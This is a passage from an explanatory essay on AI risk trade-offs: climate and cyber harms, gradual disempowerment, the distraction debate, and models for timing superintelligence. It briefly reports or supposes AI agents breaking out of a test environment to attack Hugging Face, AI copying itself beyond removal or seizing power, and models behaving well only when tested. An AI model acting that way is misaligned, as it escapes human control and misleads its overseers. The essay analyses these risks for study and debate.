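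By the same arithmetic, if the three bodies ended the soft pause by restoring all of the computing power on one day, developers would have ten to a hundred times as much as the day before, along with any better methods they had invented during the pause. The bodies would need to bring the chips back in stages, but Buterin's weekly signatures unlock either every chip or none, so his design would have to change.

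The case for keeping careful developers in front depends on whether they can hold a lead. Hobbhahn and Räuker warn that a new result can help rivals even if its inventors keep the details secret, because rivals then know it can be done. The open-source group EleutherAI claimed that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, happened the moment OpenAI published the paper. DeepSeek's $6 million model is further evidence that followers can catch up cheaply. A six-month lead still allows six months of extra testing, but only if the leading company uses the time for that instead of starting on the next model.

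## 2023 to 2026: climate damage, cybercrime and harms that add up

Climate damage and cybercrime are two of the largest harms that partial accelerationists would accept in exchange for progress, and AI could make both worse. Each looks recoverable on its own, but some philosophers and AI researchers argue that enough such harms could together destroy humanity's ability to recover.

### Data centres and the climate

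The International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, reports in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026) that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025. It expects them to use about 950 in 2030, around 3% of world demand. It also expects their carbon emissions to double to about 350 million tonnes a year in 2035, which would still be only about 2% of all emissions from electricity.

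The energy AI needs for a given task has fallen at least tenfold a year, but its total energy use has kept growing. People now also use AI to make videos and run agents, which can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short text answer.

Climate scientists estimate that the planet warms by about 0.45°C for every trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide that people emit. At 350 million tonnes a year, data centres would emit 35 billion tonnes in a century and warm the planet by about 0.016°C. Ten times those emissions would warm it by about 0.16°C. Toby Ord argues that even far greater warming is very unlikely to end humanity's prospects.

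A recoverable harm can still kill many people. In 2021 the economist Daniel Bressler estimated that every 4,434 tonnes of carbon dioxide would cause one extra death by 2100, mainly from heat, if the world did little to cut its emissions. At that rate, one year of data-centre emissions at the level projected for 2035 would eventually kill almost 80,000 people.

AI could also reduce emissions, for example by spotting faults in power grids or tuning industrial processes. In 2025 the IEA estimated that existing AI tools could cut emissions by about 1.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035 if industries adopted them widely, four times what it now expects data centres to emit. In 2026 it estimated that AI could save 3% of the world's final energy consumption. But it also found that AI could raise energy demand by 1–4% by speeding up economic growth, which might cancel the whole saving. Adoption is also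 slow, and Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* reports that less than half of global energy demand falls under policies that promote AI in the energy sector.

Full and partial accelerationists both treat climate damage as recoverable. Full accelerationists expect AI to repair it. Müller and Spielkamp's *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* cites Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in 2025 that AI's benefits for the climate alone would far outweigh the harm from its energy use. Partial accelerationists such as Vitalik Buterin think the survivors could still build clean power stations and adapt to the heat.

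Müller and Spielkamp, who work at the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, ask what happens if the promised breakthroughs, such as fusion power, come too late. They add that cheap energy might not help a town whose water a data centre is using. These are good reasons to make AI companies pay for clean power and to limit where they build. They do not make the damage existential, because data centres add so little to the warming. (The thousandfold rise in energy use that Marc Andreessen wants would be another matter.)

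### Cybercrime

The FBI received reports of $16.6 billion in losses from internet crime for 2024, a third more than for 2023. Most of the losses came from fraud, and the true total is higher because many victims never report theirs. Language models make some of this fraud easier by writing convincing messages in many languages.

Cyberattacks on hospitals and companies can do more than financial damage. In 2017 a program called WannaCry locked computers across Britain's National Health Service. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) puts the cost at £92 million. A security researcher found an off switch in the program's code on the day of the attack, and the hospitals then restored their machines. Most recoveries from cyberattacks follow the same steps of stopping the attack and repairing the damage.

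By 2026 AI could find software flaws that programmers had missed for decades. In April Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave it to selected companies and software maintainers so they could fix their programs first.

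Attackers have similar tools. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations. Claude did most of the work, and a few of the attacks succeeded. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without any human attacker directing them.

AI may make new phones and browsers safer while leaving older equipment more exposed to attack. A browser company can send a security fix to most of its users within days, but a water plant may run software that its maker stopped updating years ago, and the operator may have to shut the plant down to replace that software.

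### What would make a cyberattack existential

In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 people in Ukraine. Engineers drove to the substations, closed the switches by hand and restored power within about six hours. An attack that ended humanity's prospects would have to prevent this kind of repair nearly everywhere.

To pose an existential risk, a cyberattack would first have to hit essential systems in most of the world at about the same time. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of bringing down each of ten power grids. If the grids use unrelated equipment, so that each attack succeeds or fails independently, the chance of bringing down all ten is one in ten billion. If they all depend on the same flawed program, it could be close to 10%. Shared software makes very large failures possible. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5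 million computers around the world, though most were working again within ten days.

The damage would also have to outlast supplies of food, fuel and clean water. Software can break heavy machinery. In 2007, engineers at Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a large diesel generator by sending it badly timed commands. Replacing a big transformer can take two years or more. A months-long blackout across a continent could kill millions of people.

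Even that would not be existential if the survivors could rebuild. Humanity lived without electricity until the nineteenth century, and it is hard to see why every region with farms, tools and books would fail to recover.

A cyberattack is more likely to become existential through what it leads to than through its direct damage. It could set off a nuclear war, or let an AI copy itself to so many computers that nobody could remove it. People could clean up the botnet Dario Amodei imagines if ordinary criminals controlled it, but they might not be able to if its controller could outthink them and undo each repair. Whether anyone can still stop the attacker is therefore a better guide to whether an attack is existential than the amount of money lost.

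### Kasirzadeh's slow catastrophe

Ukraine restored power quickly because it still had engineers who could work the switches by hand. A country that had replaced them with software might have waited much longer. Several scholars have built a different account of existential risk on the idea that a society's recovery depends on what it has already lost.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, uses "decisive" for the familiar kind of catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligence. In an "accumulative" catastrophe, smaller disruptions weaken society until a shock it might otherwise have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

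Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Forged videos have made public debate almost impossible, and criminals control huge botnets of household devices. Then a cyberattack cuts power across three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. People trust neither their governments nor each other, so they cannot organise a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

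This argument gives a reason why repairs might fail, but it is less convincing about why they would fail permanently. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, and answers that the modern world is far more tightly connected, citing how one region's covid outbreak disrupted economies everywhere. These connections explain how damage spreads, but the world recovered from covid, and Kasirzadeh does not show that the survivors of her scenario would be unable to rebuild.

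She compares the process to the story of a frog that doesn't notice its water slowly heating up. Real frogs jump out when the water gets uncomfortable, so she needs to explain why people would not.

### How harms make each other worse

Adam Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that AI will cause several distinct harms, that these will make one another worse, and that the combined damage could amount to an existential catastrophe. He calls this a "polycrisis". He initially sets aside superintelligence and assumes that many people and institutions still share power and that change is slow enough for people to follow.

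If D is the damage and A, B and C are three harms, his claim about their interaction is

D(A, B and C together) > D(A) + D(B) + D(C)

As a hypothetical example, suppose that cyberattacks, mass unemployment and disinformation would each do 10 units of damage alone, and that each crisis doubles the damage from the others when they happen together. The total would be 30 units if they came at different times, but 120 if they came together, because each would do 40.

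Bales expects harms to interact mainly by weakening society's ability to respond. Inequality can cause unrest that leaves governments less able to act. Emergencies use up money and staff, as Covid did in British hospitals. Rich people can buy protection from many of the harms, which gives them less reason to fix the causes. If disinformation spreads widely, people may not agree that there is a problem.

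Harms can also limit each other. Bales mentions that a dramatic AI accident might lead to careful regulation, which could prevent other damage. He leaves such cases out because he is studying how things could go badly wrong, much as NASA studies how a space mission might fail. This is a sensible way to look for dangers, but it cannot show how likely they are.

His most useful point is that ordinary harms could make an AI takeover easier. A united and well-run society might stop an AI that tried to seize power, but the AI would need less ability to succeed against a divided society that had already handed many decisions to machines. Even someone who fears only a decisive catastrophe therefore has reason to care about ordinary harms.

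### Losing control without a collapse

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how permanent loss could occur without a collapse or a rebellious AI. It argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well because they depend on people. About 60% of US national income pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Governments need people to pay taxes and to serve as soldiers and police officers, who can refuse orders.

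If machines could do all this work better and more cheaply, that dependence would disappear. Companies that kept people in charge would lose business to those that did not, and countries would face similar pressure from their rivals. This could happen even if each AI system did exactly what its owner asked, so solving alignment in the usual sense would not prevent it.

At first people might be richer than ever while losing their say in how society runs. Later they might no longer be able to afford land and energy, because machines could use both more profitably. Kulveit and colleagues think this could eventually lead to extinction. They count a permanent loss of influence as an existential catastrophe even if people remain comfortable.

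Their argument seriously challenges Andreessen's expectation that markets will keep serving people however capable machines become. Like Samuel Hammond's worry about many small, sensible decisions, it also describes a danger that Buterin's test would miss, because an AI accountant helps neither attackers nor defenders.

### One chain and its weakest link

Their argument supplies most of the steps in a chain from ordinary job losses to irreversible loss:

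| Step | What happens | What could interrupt it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI does most paid work, and wages fall | Employers or customers still prefer people |
| 2 | Governments live mainly on taxes from AI profits | Citizens own large shares of the AI companies |
| 3 | Most households depend on state payments | Constitutions and courts protect the payments |
| 4 | AI replaces soldiers, police and officials | Laws keep people in these jobs |
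| 5 | Citizens fail to reverse the process while they still can | Elections, strikes and protests |
| 6 | The loss of influence becomes permanent | The machines fail, or their owners fall out |

Kulveit and colleagues support the middle of the chain by pointing to states that live on oil or similar income, which are often less responsive to their citizens. That evidence is mixed. Norway earns a great deal from oil but has remained a democracy, probably because it had strong democratic institutions before it discovered oil.

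Step 5 is the weakest. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group describe feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that might slow the process. People in these scenarios do little to resist the slide towards catastrophe, whereas real people argue about new technologies, organise against them and sometimes change their course. The IEA already reports that communities are opposing data centres.

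Kulveit and colleagues answer that fixing one system can put more strain on another. If a government taxes AI companies and shares out the money, for example, citizens become more dependent on the government. Companies can also spend their growing wealth on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades.

But the tobacco companies eventually lost many of those fights. Governments taxed cigarettes, banned advertising and restricted smoking in public places. The campaigners had time to win because the companies could not replace voters or the police. Citizens facing powerful AI would have less time, since step 4 would remove some of their means of resistance. Step 5 is therefore weak at first and becomes stronger as the process advances.

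Much depends on this step. Suppose each of the other five has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have. If citizens have a 10% chance of failing to react in time, the whole chain has about a 3% chance of finishing. If their chance of failing is 50%, that rises to about 16%. Nobody has measured any of these probabilities, but the example shows that evidence about this step would matter most.

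Jedlička thinks fear of advanced AI could cause severe social conflict before the technology arrives. He calls this break a "social singularity". Such resistance might stop gradual disempowerment but still do great damage.

The distinction between recoverable and existential harm still holds after these arguments, but harms cannot be classified one at a time, because one harm can make another harder to repair. Mass unemployment, for example, is easier to repair in a country whose citizens can vote out their government. Scott Alexander's gambler can accept a loss because he can still bet again. A society that loses free elections, or the last engineers who can run a power station by hand, loses part of its ability to recover. Partial accelerationists can keep their exception for superintelligence, but by their own reasoning they should also protect what people need to recover from everything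 else.

### The charge of distraction

Critics who focus on AI's present harms think existential risk gets too much attention. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that the editors of the journal *Nature* told readers to stop "talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

The software engineer and writer Molly White made a similar case in late 2023. In Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, she argues that effective altruists and e/acc both assume an enormously powerful AI will arrive soon. In her view, talk of extinction or of curing every disease then makes it easy to forget badly paid data workers, biased algorithms and artists who are losing their rights, which is very convenient for people who profit from AI.

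Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the philosopher Émile Torres trace both movements to the same seven overlapping outlooks, which they abbreviate as TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism (the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions). In a 2024 paper, they recommend building AI for defined tasks, so that engineers can test it properly, instead of trying to build AGI.

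Torres, writing in Truthdig, calls the quarrel between e/acc and longtermist effective altruists a "family dispute". On an imaginary map of ideologies five feet across, Torres puts the two about an inch apart and about three feet from researchers who study AI's present harms. Both groups want a vast future population that spreads through space and uses far more energy, and both would accept machine successors if they were conscious. Torres also says that many longtermists oppose government regulation of most things except AGI and a few other advanced technologies.

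This fairly describes many people in the debate. Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for a few days in November 2023, described himself as a "doomer" who was "basically e/acc on literally everything" except building human-level AI, which is a form of partial accelerationism. The description also fits the history, since Eliezer Yudkowsky began by trying to speed up the development of superintelligence.

But the small difference Torres sees between the two groups includes whether AI might kill everyone, and their answers lead to opposite policies. People can also fear extinction without holding any of the seven outlooks. Someone who cares only about people alive today, and has no wish to settle space, still has reason to worry about an AI that could kill them all.

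Müller and Spielkamp focus more on money and influence. They report that Open Philanthropy, a large funder with roots in effective altruism, has given $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment. It also paid for a fellow in the office of Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the US Senate's work on AI policy. They argue that warnings about extinction don't trouble companies, because profits will continue if the danger never arrives and won't matter if it does.

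The fellowship shows that people who fear extinction gained access to power, but not that they pushed anyone else out. The $336 million is also less than a thousandth of the $400 billion that the IEA says the largest technology companies invested in 2025. And companies do stand to lose if governments act on the warnings, which would help explain why OpenAI, Google and Meta fought California's SB 1047.

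Müller and Spielkamp also propose their own chain, in which human rights violations weaken democracy until countries can no longer work together against existential threats. They consider this about as plausible a route to collapse as misaligned AI, though they say it needs more research. If they are right, work on present harms and work to prevent extinction partly serve the same purpose, so it makes less sense to treat them as rivals.

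*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into causal steps. In one version, talk of extinction produces hype, hype attracts investment, and the investment draws attention away from present harms. The paper suggests a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the fear. Even if talk of extinction did add to the hype, people would not necessarily have cared less about bias or fraud.

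### An experiment on distraction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether these narratives make people care less about AI's immediate harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, 1,500 of them in the United Kingdom and the rest in the United States. They balanced the samples for gender and political ideology and registered their hypotheses in advance.

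The study assigned participants to one of four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as an existential threat. A second group read about AI's immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that each group's headlines would differ in subject but not tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

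The table shows how much the existential headlines changed the average rating. The adjusted p-value is roughly the chance of a result at least this strong if the headlines made no difference, corrected for the large number of tests. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
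| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The studies found little evidence that talk of extinction distracts people from immediate harms. Only one rating of immediate harm fell. In the second study, participants who had read about extinction expected the impact of immediate harms to be 0.42 points smaller, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The third and largest study did not find the same effect. The existential headlines made participants more worried about existential harm, but only by about a quarter of a point on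 the five-point scale. In every group of the third study, participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't immediately make people stop caring about bias or job losses. It is weaker evidence about the effect of months of news coverage, since participants read five headlines and answered soon afterwards. The control group read nothing, so some of the rise in concern may come from reading any alarming news about AI.

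A rating scale also leaves out the scarcity the critics have in mind. A participant can rate both kinds of harm ten out of ten, but an editor has one front page and a foundation has a fixed budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also makes this distinction, noting that the experiment does not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A public survey could not settle that, because the public does not set summit agendas or award research grants.

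In 2023, governments and foundations addressed both ordinary harms and existential risk, but the balance varied. In August, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, after a five-year grant of $570,000 in 2021. President Biden's executive order on AI in October covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as catastrophic risks. At Britain's AI Safety Summit in November, however, three of the four round tables on risk dealt with subjects linked to existential danger.

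None of these cases shows what the same people would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. A better test would compare the budgets, over several years, of many foundations and regulators that took up existential risk early, late or not at all.

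## 2024 to 2026: calculating how much risk is worth taking for speed

Anyone who thinks AI could bring enormous benefits but might also cause extinction has to decide how much of that risk is worth accepting. A few economists and philosophers have tried to calculate this, and their answers range from about 2% to 97%, mainly because they count different benefits and different people.

### Growth as a way out of danger

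Leopold Aschenbrenner made an early attempt at this calculation before he worked at OpenAI. In his abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk and growth* (2019), he suggests that humanity is in what Carl Sagan called a "time of perils" partly because people are not yet rich enough to spend much on safety. On this view, faster growth raises the danger at first but gets people through the period sooner. He expected risk to follow a Kuznets curve, rising and then falling. Economists look for the same pattern in pollution, which tends to get worse as a country industrialises and then better once its people can afford to clean up.

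*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) gives two reasons why speeding up all technology together would make a catastrophe less likely in the long run. First, humanity would spend less time at each dangerous level of technology. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the time of perils lasts 50 years and carries a 1% risk of extinction each year. Humanity then has a 61% chance of surviving it. If doubling growth shortens the period to 25 years, the chance rises to 78%. Second, richer people gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they will give up more consumption for safety. The abstract of a later version, in Marginal Revolution's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), concludes that the growth rate with the lowest risk is "typically positive and may easily be high".

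The first reason fails if the danger comes from the inventing itself. If developers who work twice as fast also run twice the risk each year, 25 years at 2% leaves a 60% chance of survival, about the same as 50 years at 1%. This is Bostrom's distinction between state risks and step risks again, and superintelligence is mostly a step risk. In *Existential risk and growth*, Aschenbrenner and Trammell (2024) allow that acceleration stops helping if it directly adds enough to the total risk, or if governments fail badly enough.

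Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, doubts the second reason. In a comment quoted under *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, he objects that the original model treats safety policy as a single decision by all of humanity about how to trade consumption against danger, whereas real companies and countries compete. Each keeps most of the profit from going faster and shares the danger with everybody else, so a very rich world could still race. The growth models are therefore a much weaker argument for speeding up the one technology that may cause most of the danger than they are against stopping economic growth for the sake of safety, which few partial accelerationists want to do.

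### What more consumption is worth

In *The AI Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2024) asks when people should continue AI's rapid progress and when they should stop. In his basic example, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year, but each year that people use it, there is a 1% chance that it kills everyone. They can stop using it whenever they like and keep what they have gained.

Another year of AI therefore raises everyone's consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of losing everything. That is a good trade as long as a year of life is worth less than ten times what a person consumes in a year. Jones starts with a multiple of about six, based on how much people in the United States will pay to avoid small risks of death. The multiple rises as people get richer, because an extra dollar matters less to them, and eventually it reaches ten, when another year of AI is no longer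 worth the risk.

How soon it reaches ten depends on a number called γ (gamma), which measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption is worth as much as the last one. Economists call this log utility. Working the example through gives these results:

| γ | Value of each doubling, compared with the one before | Best time to stop | Consumption by then | Total risk of extinction |
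|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The same | 40 years | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | Half | 4.5 years | 1.6 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | A quarter | 2.4 years | 1.3 times today's | 2% |

Jones calls the results for log utility (γ = 1) "remarkably unconcerned with existential risk". Economists commonly use values of γ between 1 and 3, so standard economic assumptions can justify either accepting a one-in-three chance of human extinction or refusing to risk more than a few per cent. Jones does not claim to know which is right.

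When γ is 2 or more, the value of consumption has a ceiling. In the middle row, even infinite wealth would raise the value of a year of life by only a sixth. That could justify at most a one-in-seven chance of extinction, and less if people would have grown richer anyway. The material abundance that Marc Andreessen promises is therefore a poor reason to risk extinction, unless the value of extra consumption falls very slowly as people get richer.

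Extra years of life hold their value better than extra goods, because people who already own enough usually still want to live longer. When Jones assumes that AI reduces deaths from other causes as well as raising incomes, the model implies that people should tolerate far more risk. Houlden's 2024 extension of *The AI Dilemma* adds the option of pausing to make AI safer. A coding error affected the original results. With the corrected code, released in August 2025, a pause is best in some cases.

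### The 97% threshold

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) treats longer life as the main benefit of superintelligence. Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day, so a world without superintelligence is not safe either. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom answers that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it.

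In Bostrom's simplest model, there are only two choices, launching superintelligence now or never. The average person alive today has about 40 years left, since world life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. Bostrom assumes that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing, so that everyone would face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate, people would live roughly 1,400 more years on average (1 ÷ 0.0007).

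If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which means that x must be less than 1 − 40 ÷ 1,400, or about 97%. The result depends heavily on curing ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the threshold would fall to 33%, or to 67% if life also became twice as good.

Bostrom has since said that it would be highly misleading to call a 97% risk acceptable on this basis. The calculation only shows that a gamble can raise the average lifespan even when it will almost certainly kill everyone. It also leaves out the obvious alternative of waiting until the gamble is safer.

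### When to launch

Waiting gives researchers time to reduce the risk, but people die in the meantime. Suppose that a launch today would carry a 50% chance of killing everyone, that safety research cuts this risk at a continuous rate of 10% a year, and that one person in 40 dies each year. Someone deciding whether to wait one more year would compare two numbers:

| Risk if launched now | Reduction from another year of research | Loss because people die before the launch |
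|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 points | 1.25 points |
| 20% | 2 points | 2 points |
| 10% | 1 point | 2.25 points |

The right-hand column is 2.5% of the chance of success, because the people who die during the year lose that chance. Waiting is clearly right at 50% and clearly wrong at 10%, and the two numbers balance at 20%. The exact answer is slightly lower, because people who wait also get to live through the year. In Bostrom's appendix, the best risk at launch works out as

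p* = (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the death rate before launch (1 ÷ 40), m₁ is the rate afterwards (1 ÷ 1,400) and r is the rate at which the risk falls. With r = 0.1, p* is 19.4%. The risk takes ln(50 ÷ 19.4) ÷ 0.1 years to fall that far, or about nine and a half years.

Bostrom's table gives 9.4 years for this case. The figure differs slightly because he takes "10% a year" to mean that exactly a tenth of the risk disappears each year, which makes r about 0.105. By the launch date, 21% of the people alive today would have died. The rest would have an 81% chance of surviving the launch, so each person's overall chance of reaching the long life would be about 64%, compared with 50% for an immediate launch.

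The 2.5% death rate in this example is too high for the near future. By Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, which is less than 0.8% of the world's population. His model spreads deaths evenly over time, but most people die old, so most of today's population will survive the next few decades, and the share who die each year will rise as they age. With a more realistic death rate of 1%, the same formula gives a launch after about 18 years, at a risk of 8.4%. That is nearly double the wait in the example, even for someone who cares only about people now alive.

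### Discounting, better lives and the worst-off

Bostrom then adds complications one by one. For a starting risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, they change the answer less than one might expect:

| Assumption added to those above it | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| None (the basic model) | 9.4 years | 19% |
| People value each year 3% less than the year before | 11.3 years | 15% |
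| Life after launch is twice as good | 6.7 years | 25% |
| Extra years matter less to people who already have many | 8.4 years | 21% |

Discounting favours waiting because it reduces the value of the extra years of life. At 3% a year, 1,400 more years are worth only about 33 of today's years, and an ordinary remaining life is worth about 18. Discounting matters much more to the choice between now and never, where it lowers the threshold for acceptable risk from 97% to 44%. The 97% figure, the most famous in the paper, therefore depends on caring about the year 3000 as much as about next year.

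The prospect of better lives after launch has the opposite effect, but only up to a point. Once life after launch is attractive enough, the best launch date depends mainly on the chance of reaching that life, and making it a thousand times better hardly changes the date.

The last row allows for caution about risking death. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once. He assumes a mild degree of caution, taken from studies in health economics. Ignoring discounting, a person that cautious would refuse the coin flip but accept a 40% chance of immediate death to double their remaining life. Very few people would do that either, so the model probably still understates how cautious people are about dying.

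Bostrom also considers giving extra weight to the worst-off, as many theories of fairness do. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and may not survive a long wait, so this favours an earlier launch. He responds to the objection that a 70-year-old has already had a full life, which would shift the weight to the young and favour waiting. He thinks this confuses age with the frailty and loneliness that usually come with it, and cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health.

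The formula shows how sharply people's interests conflict. A person with a 5% chance of dying this year, typical at around 80, gains from a launch once the risk is below about 33%. A 40-year-old with a 0.2% chance gains from a launch only once the risk is below about 1.3%. Averaging across people produces one launch date but gives the 40-year-old no reason to accept it.

### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

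Safety research will probably progress unevenly. Before AGI exists, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess what will carry over. Once they have the real system, they can test it in confinement and use it to help with their research. Bostrom expects a burst of progress at that stage, followed by diminishing returns.

In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until it arrives. The risk then falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next year, and slowly after that. If the risk starts at 50%, it is still 39% when AGI arrives. The best choice is then to pause for 1.3 years, which lowers the risk to 20%.

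If people could also speed up the first stage, the best plan in this scenario would be to build AGI immediately, pause for the same 1.3 years, and launch at a risk of 26%. Bostrom calls this strategy "swift to harbor, slow to berth". It is an unusual form of partial accelerationism because he would slow only the last stage of a technology and hurry the rest. Dario Amodei's view that a pause in 2023 would have taught researchers little also supports pausing late.

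Bostrom chose the 70% and the 25% for illustration, and nobody has measured them. The plan also works only if a system can be studied safely before it is safe to release. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from inside a test environment, so studying a system before release may be dangerous too.

He also models a developer who tests the system repeatedly and launches only when the results are good enough. In the same scenario, when the developer is initially unsure how dangerous the system is, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. The benefit is modest partly because he assumes that the tests are infrequent and not very sensitive. But he also assumes that a dangerous system fails them more often. Real tests would be less informative if models detected them and behaved well during them. Bostrom adds that testing is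 useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on bad results.

### How a pause could do harm

Most of Bostrom's paper treats the launch date as something people can simply choose. Near the end he lists ways in which trying to choose it could backfire:

- A pause comes too early, achieves little, and makes people unwilling to pause again when it would help.
- Work moves to less careful companies or countries, or into military programmes that a ban exempts.
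- Computing power and better methods accumulate, so progress is explosive when the pause ends.
- Governments build a system of control to enforce the pause, and it outlasts its purpose.
- A short pause becomes permanent, and nobody ever gets the benefits.

The last danger he describes is that each new launch date looks too soon when it arrives. He compares this to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water.

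Bostrom thinks the least harmful kind of pause is one where the leading developer uses up its lead on extra safety work. This needs no new authority, and it ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he thinks the leaders are only a few months ahead, while the best pause in the scenario above lasts more than a year, so companies would need an agreement with their rivals to pause that long. He suggests that if the United States and China were level, they might both suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres were idle.

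A critic in the discussion under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* replies that several items on Bostrom's list describe a pause that failed rather than one that did harm. For example, if development continues secretly elsewhere, the world hasn't really paused. The critic is partly right, but a government has to choose between policies that might fail, and a failed attempt at a pause can leave things worse than before. The list is most useful as a guide to designing a pause. It doesn't show that attempting one would do more harm than good on average, because Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely any of the failures are.

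### Barnett's case: lives now against lives now

Matthew Barnett reached a more accelerationist conclusion in January 2026. He started from "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom's older argument that even a small cut in extinction risk is worth a very long delay. Barnett thinks this is sound for an asteroid, which could leave a dead planet and an empty universe. But an AI that killed humanity would remain, he argues, and could build its own civilisation and spread through space. The vast future Bostrom wanted to protect might then still happen, with machines in place of people.

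Barnett calls this a catastrophe of replacement and considers it an absolute disaster for the eight billion people it would kill, but he argues that the loss no longer outweighs everything else. He thinks people should weigh the chance that AI kills those eight billion against the chance that it saves them. He adds that in one of Yudkowsky's scenarios an AI kills everyone with advanced nanotechnology, and that an AI able to build that could presumably also cure ageing.

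For example, he would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one point. Both choices can be checked using the figure of 170,000 deaths a day. Cutting extinction risk by one point saves 80 million lives on average (1% of eight billion), while a year's delay loses 62 million if AI would have prevented every death.

| Delay | Cut in extinction risk | Lives saved on average | Lives lost to the delay |
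|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10 points | 800 million | 62 million |
| 1 year | 1 point | 80 million | 62 million |
| 10 years | 1 point | 80 million | 620 million |

Barnett is right about both examples, given his way of counting. (His estimate of nearly a billion deaths from the ten-year delay is too high at the current death rate, but this doesn't affect the conclusion.) A year's delay breaks even if it cuts the risk by about 0.8 percentage points. The break-even point was a tenth of a percentage point when other existential risks, by Toby Ord's figures, were the only reason not to wait. Counting deaths from ordinary causes therefore means that a delay must cut the risk by about eight times as much to be justified.

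Delay can still be reasonable under Barnett's moral argument. Stephen McAleese guesses that a year of alignment research would cut the risk by about one percentage point, which is just above the break-even line. An accelerationist who accepts Barnett's argument still has to show that a year of delay would reduce the risk by less than the break-even amount.

The 0.8 figure also assumes that AI would eventually prevent all deaths. A slow rollout would not change the figure much, because a one-year delay would still push the whole rollout back by a year. But if AI could prevent only half of all deaths, or if specialised medical programs would have prevented half of them anyway, the break-even point would fall to 0.4. If AI cured diseases without stopping ageing, many of the people it saved would be old and would gain only some extra years, while a child killed in a catastrophe would lose a whole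 lifetime.

Barnett believes that the chance of AI causing extinction is very low and that delay would hardly reduce it. Given these beliefs, he would favour speed on almost any moral view that gives weight to people alive today, so he does not rely on a close calculation.

### Would machine successors make up for the loss?

Barnett's argument works only if a future full of machines could have value. Bostrom has described a machine future without value as a Disneyland without children, a world of marvels with nobody there to enjoy them. Barnett replies that people have no good reason to think only living tissue can produce a mind that matters.

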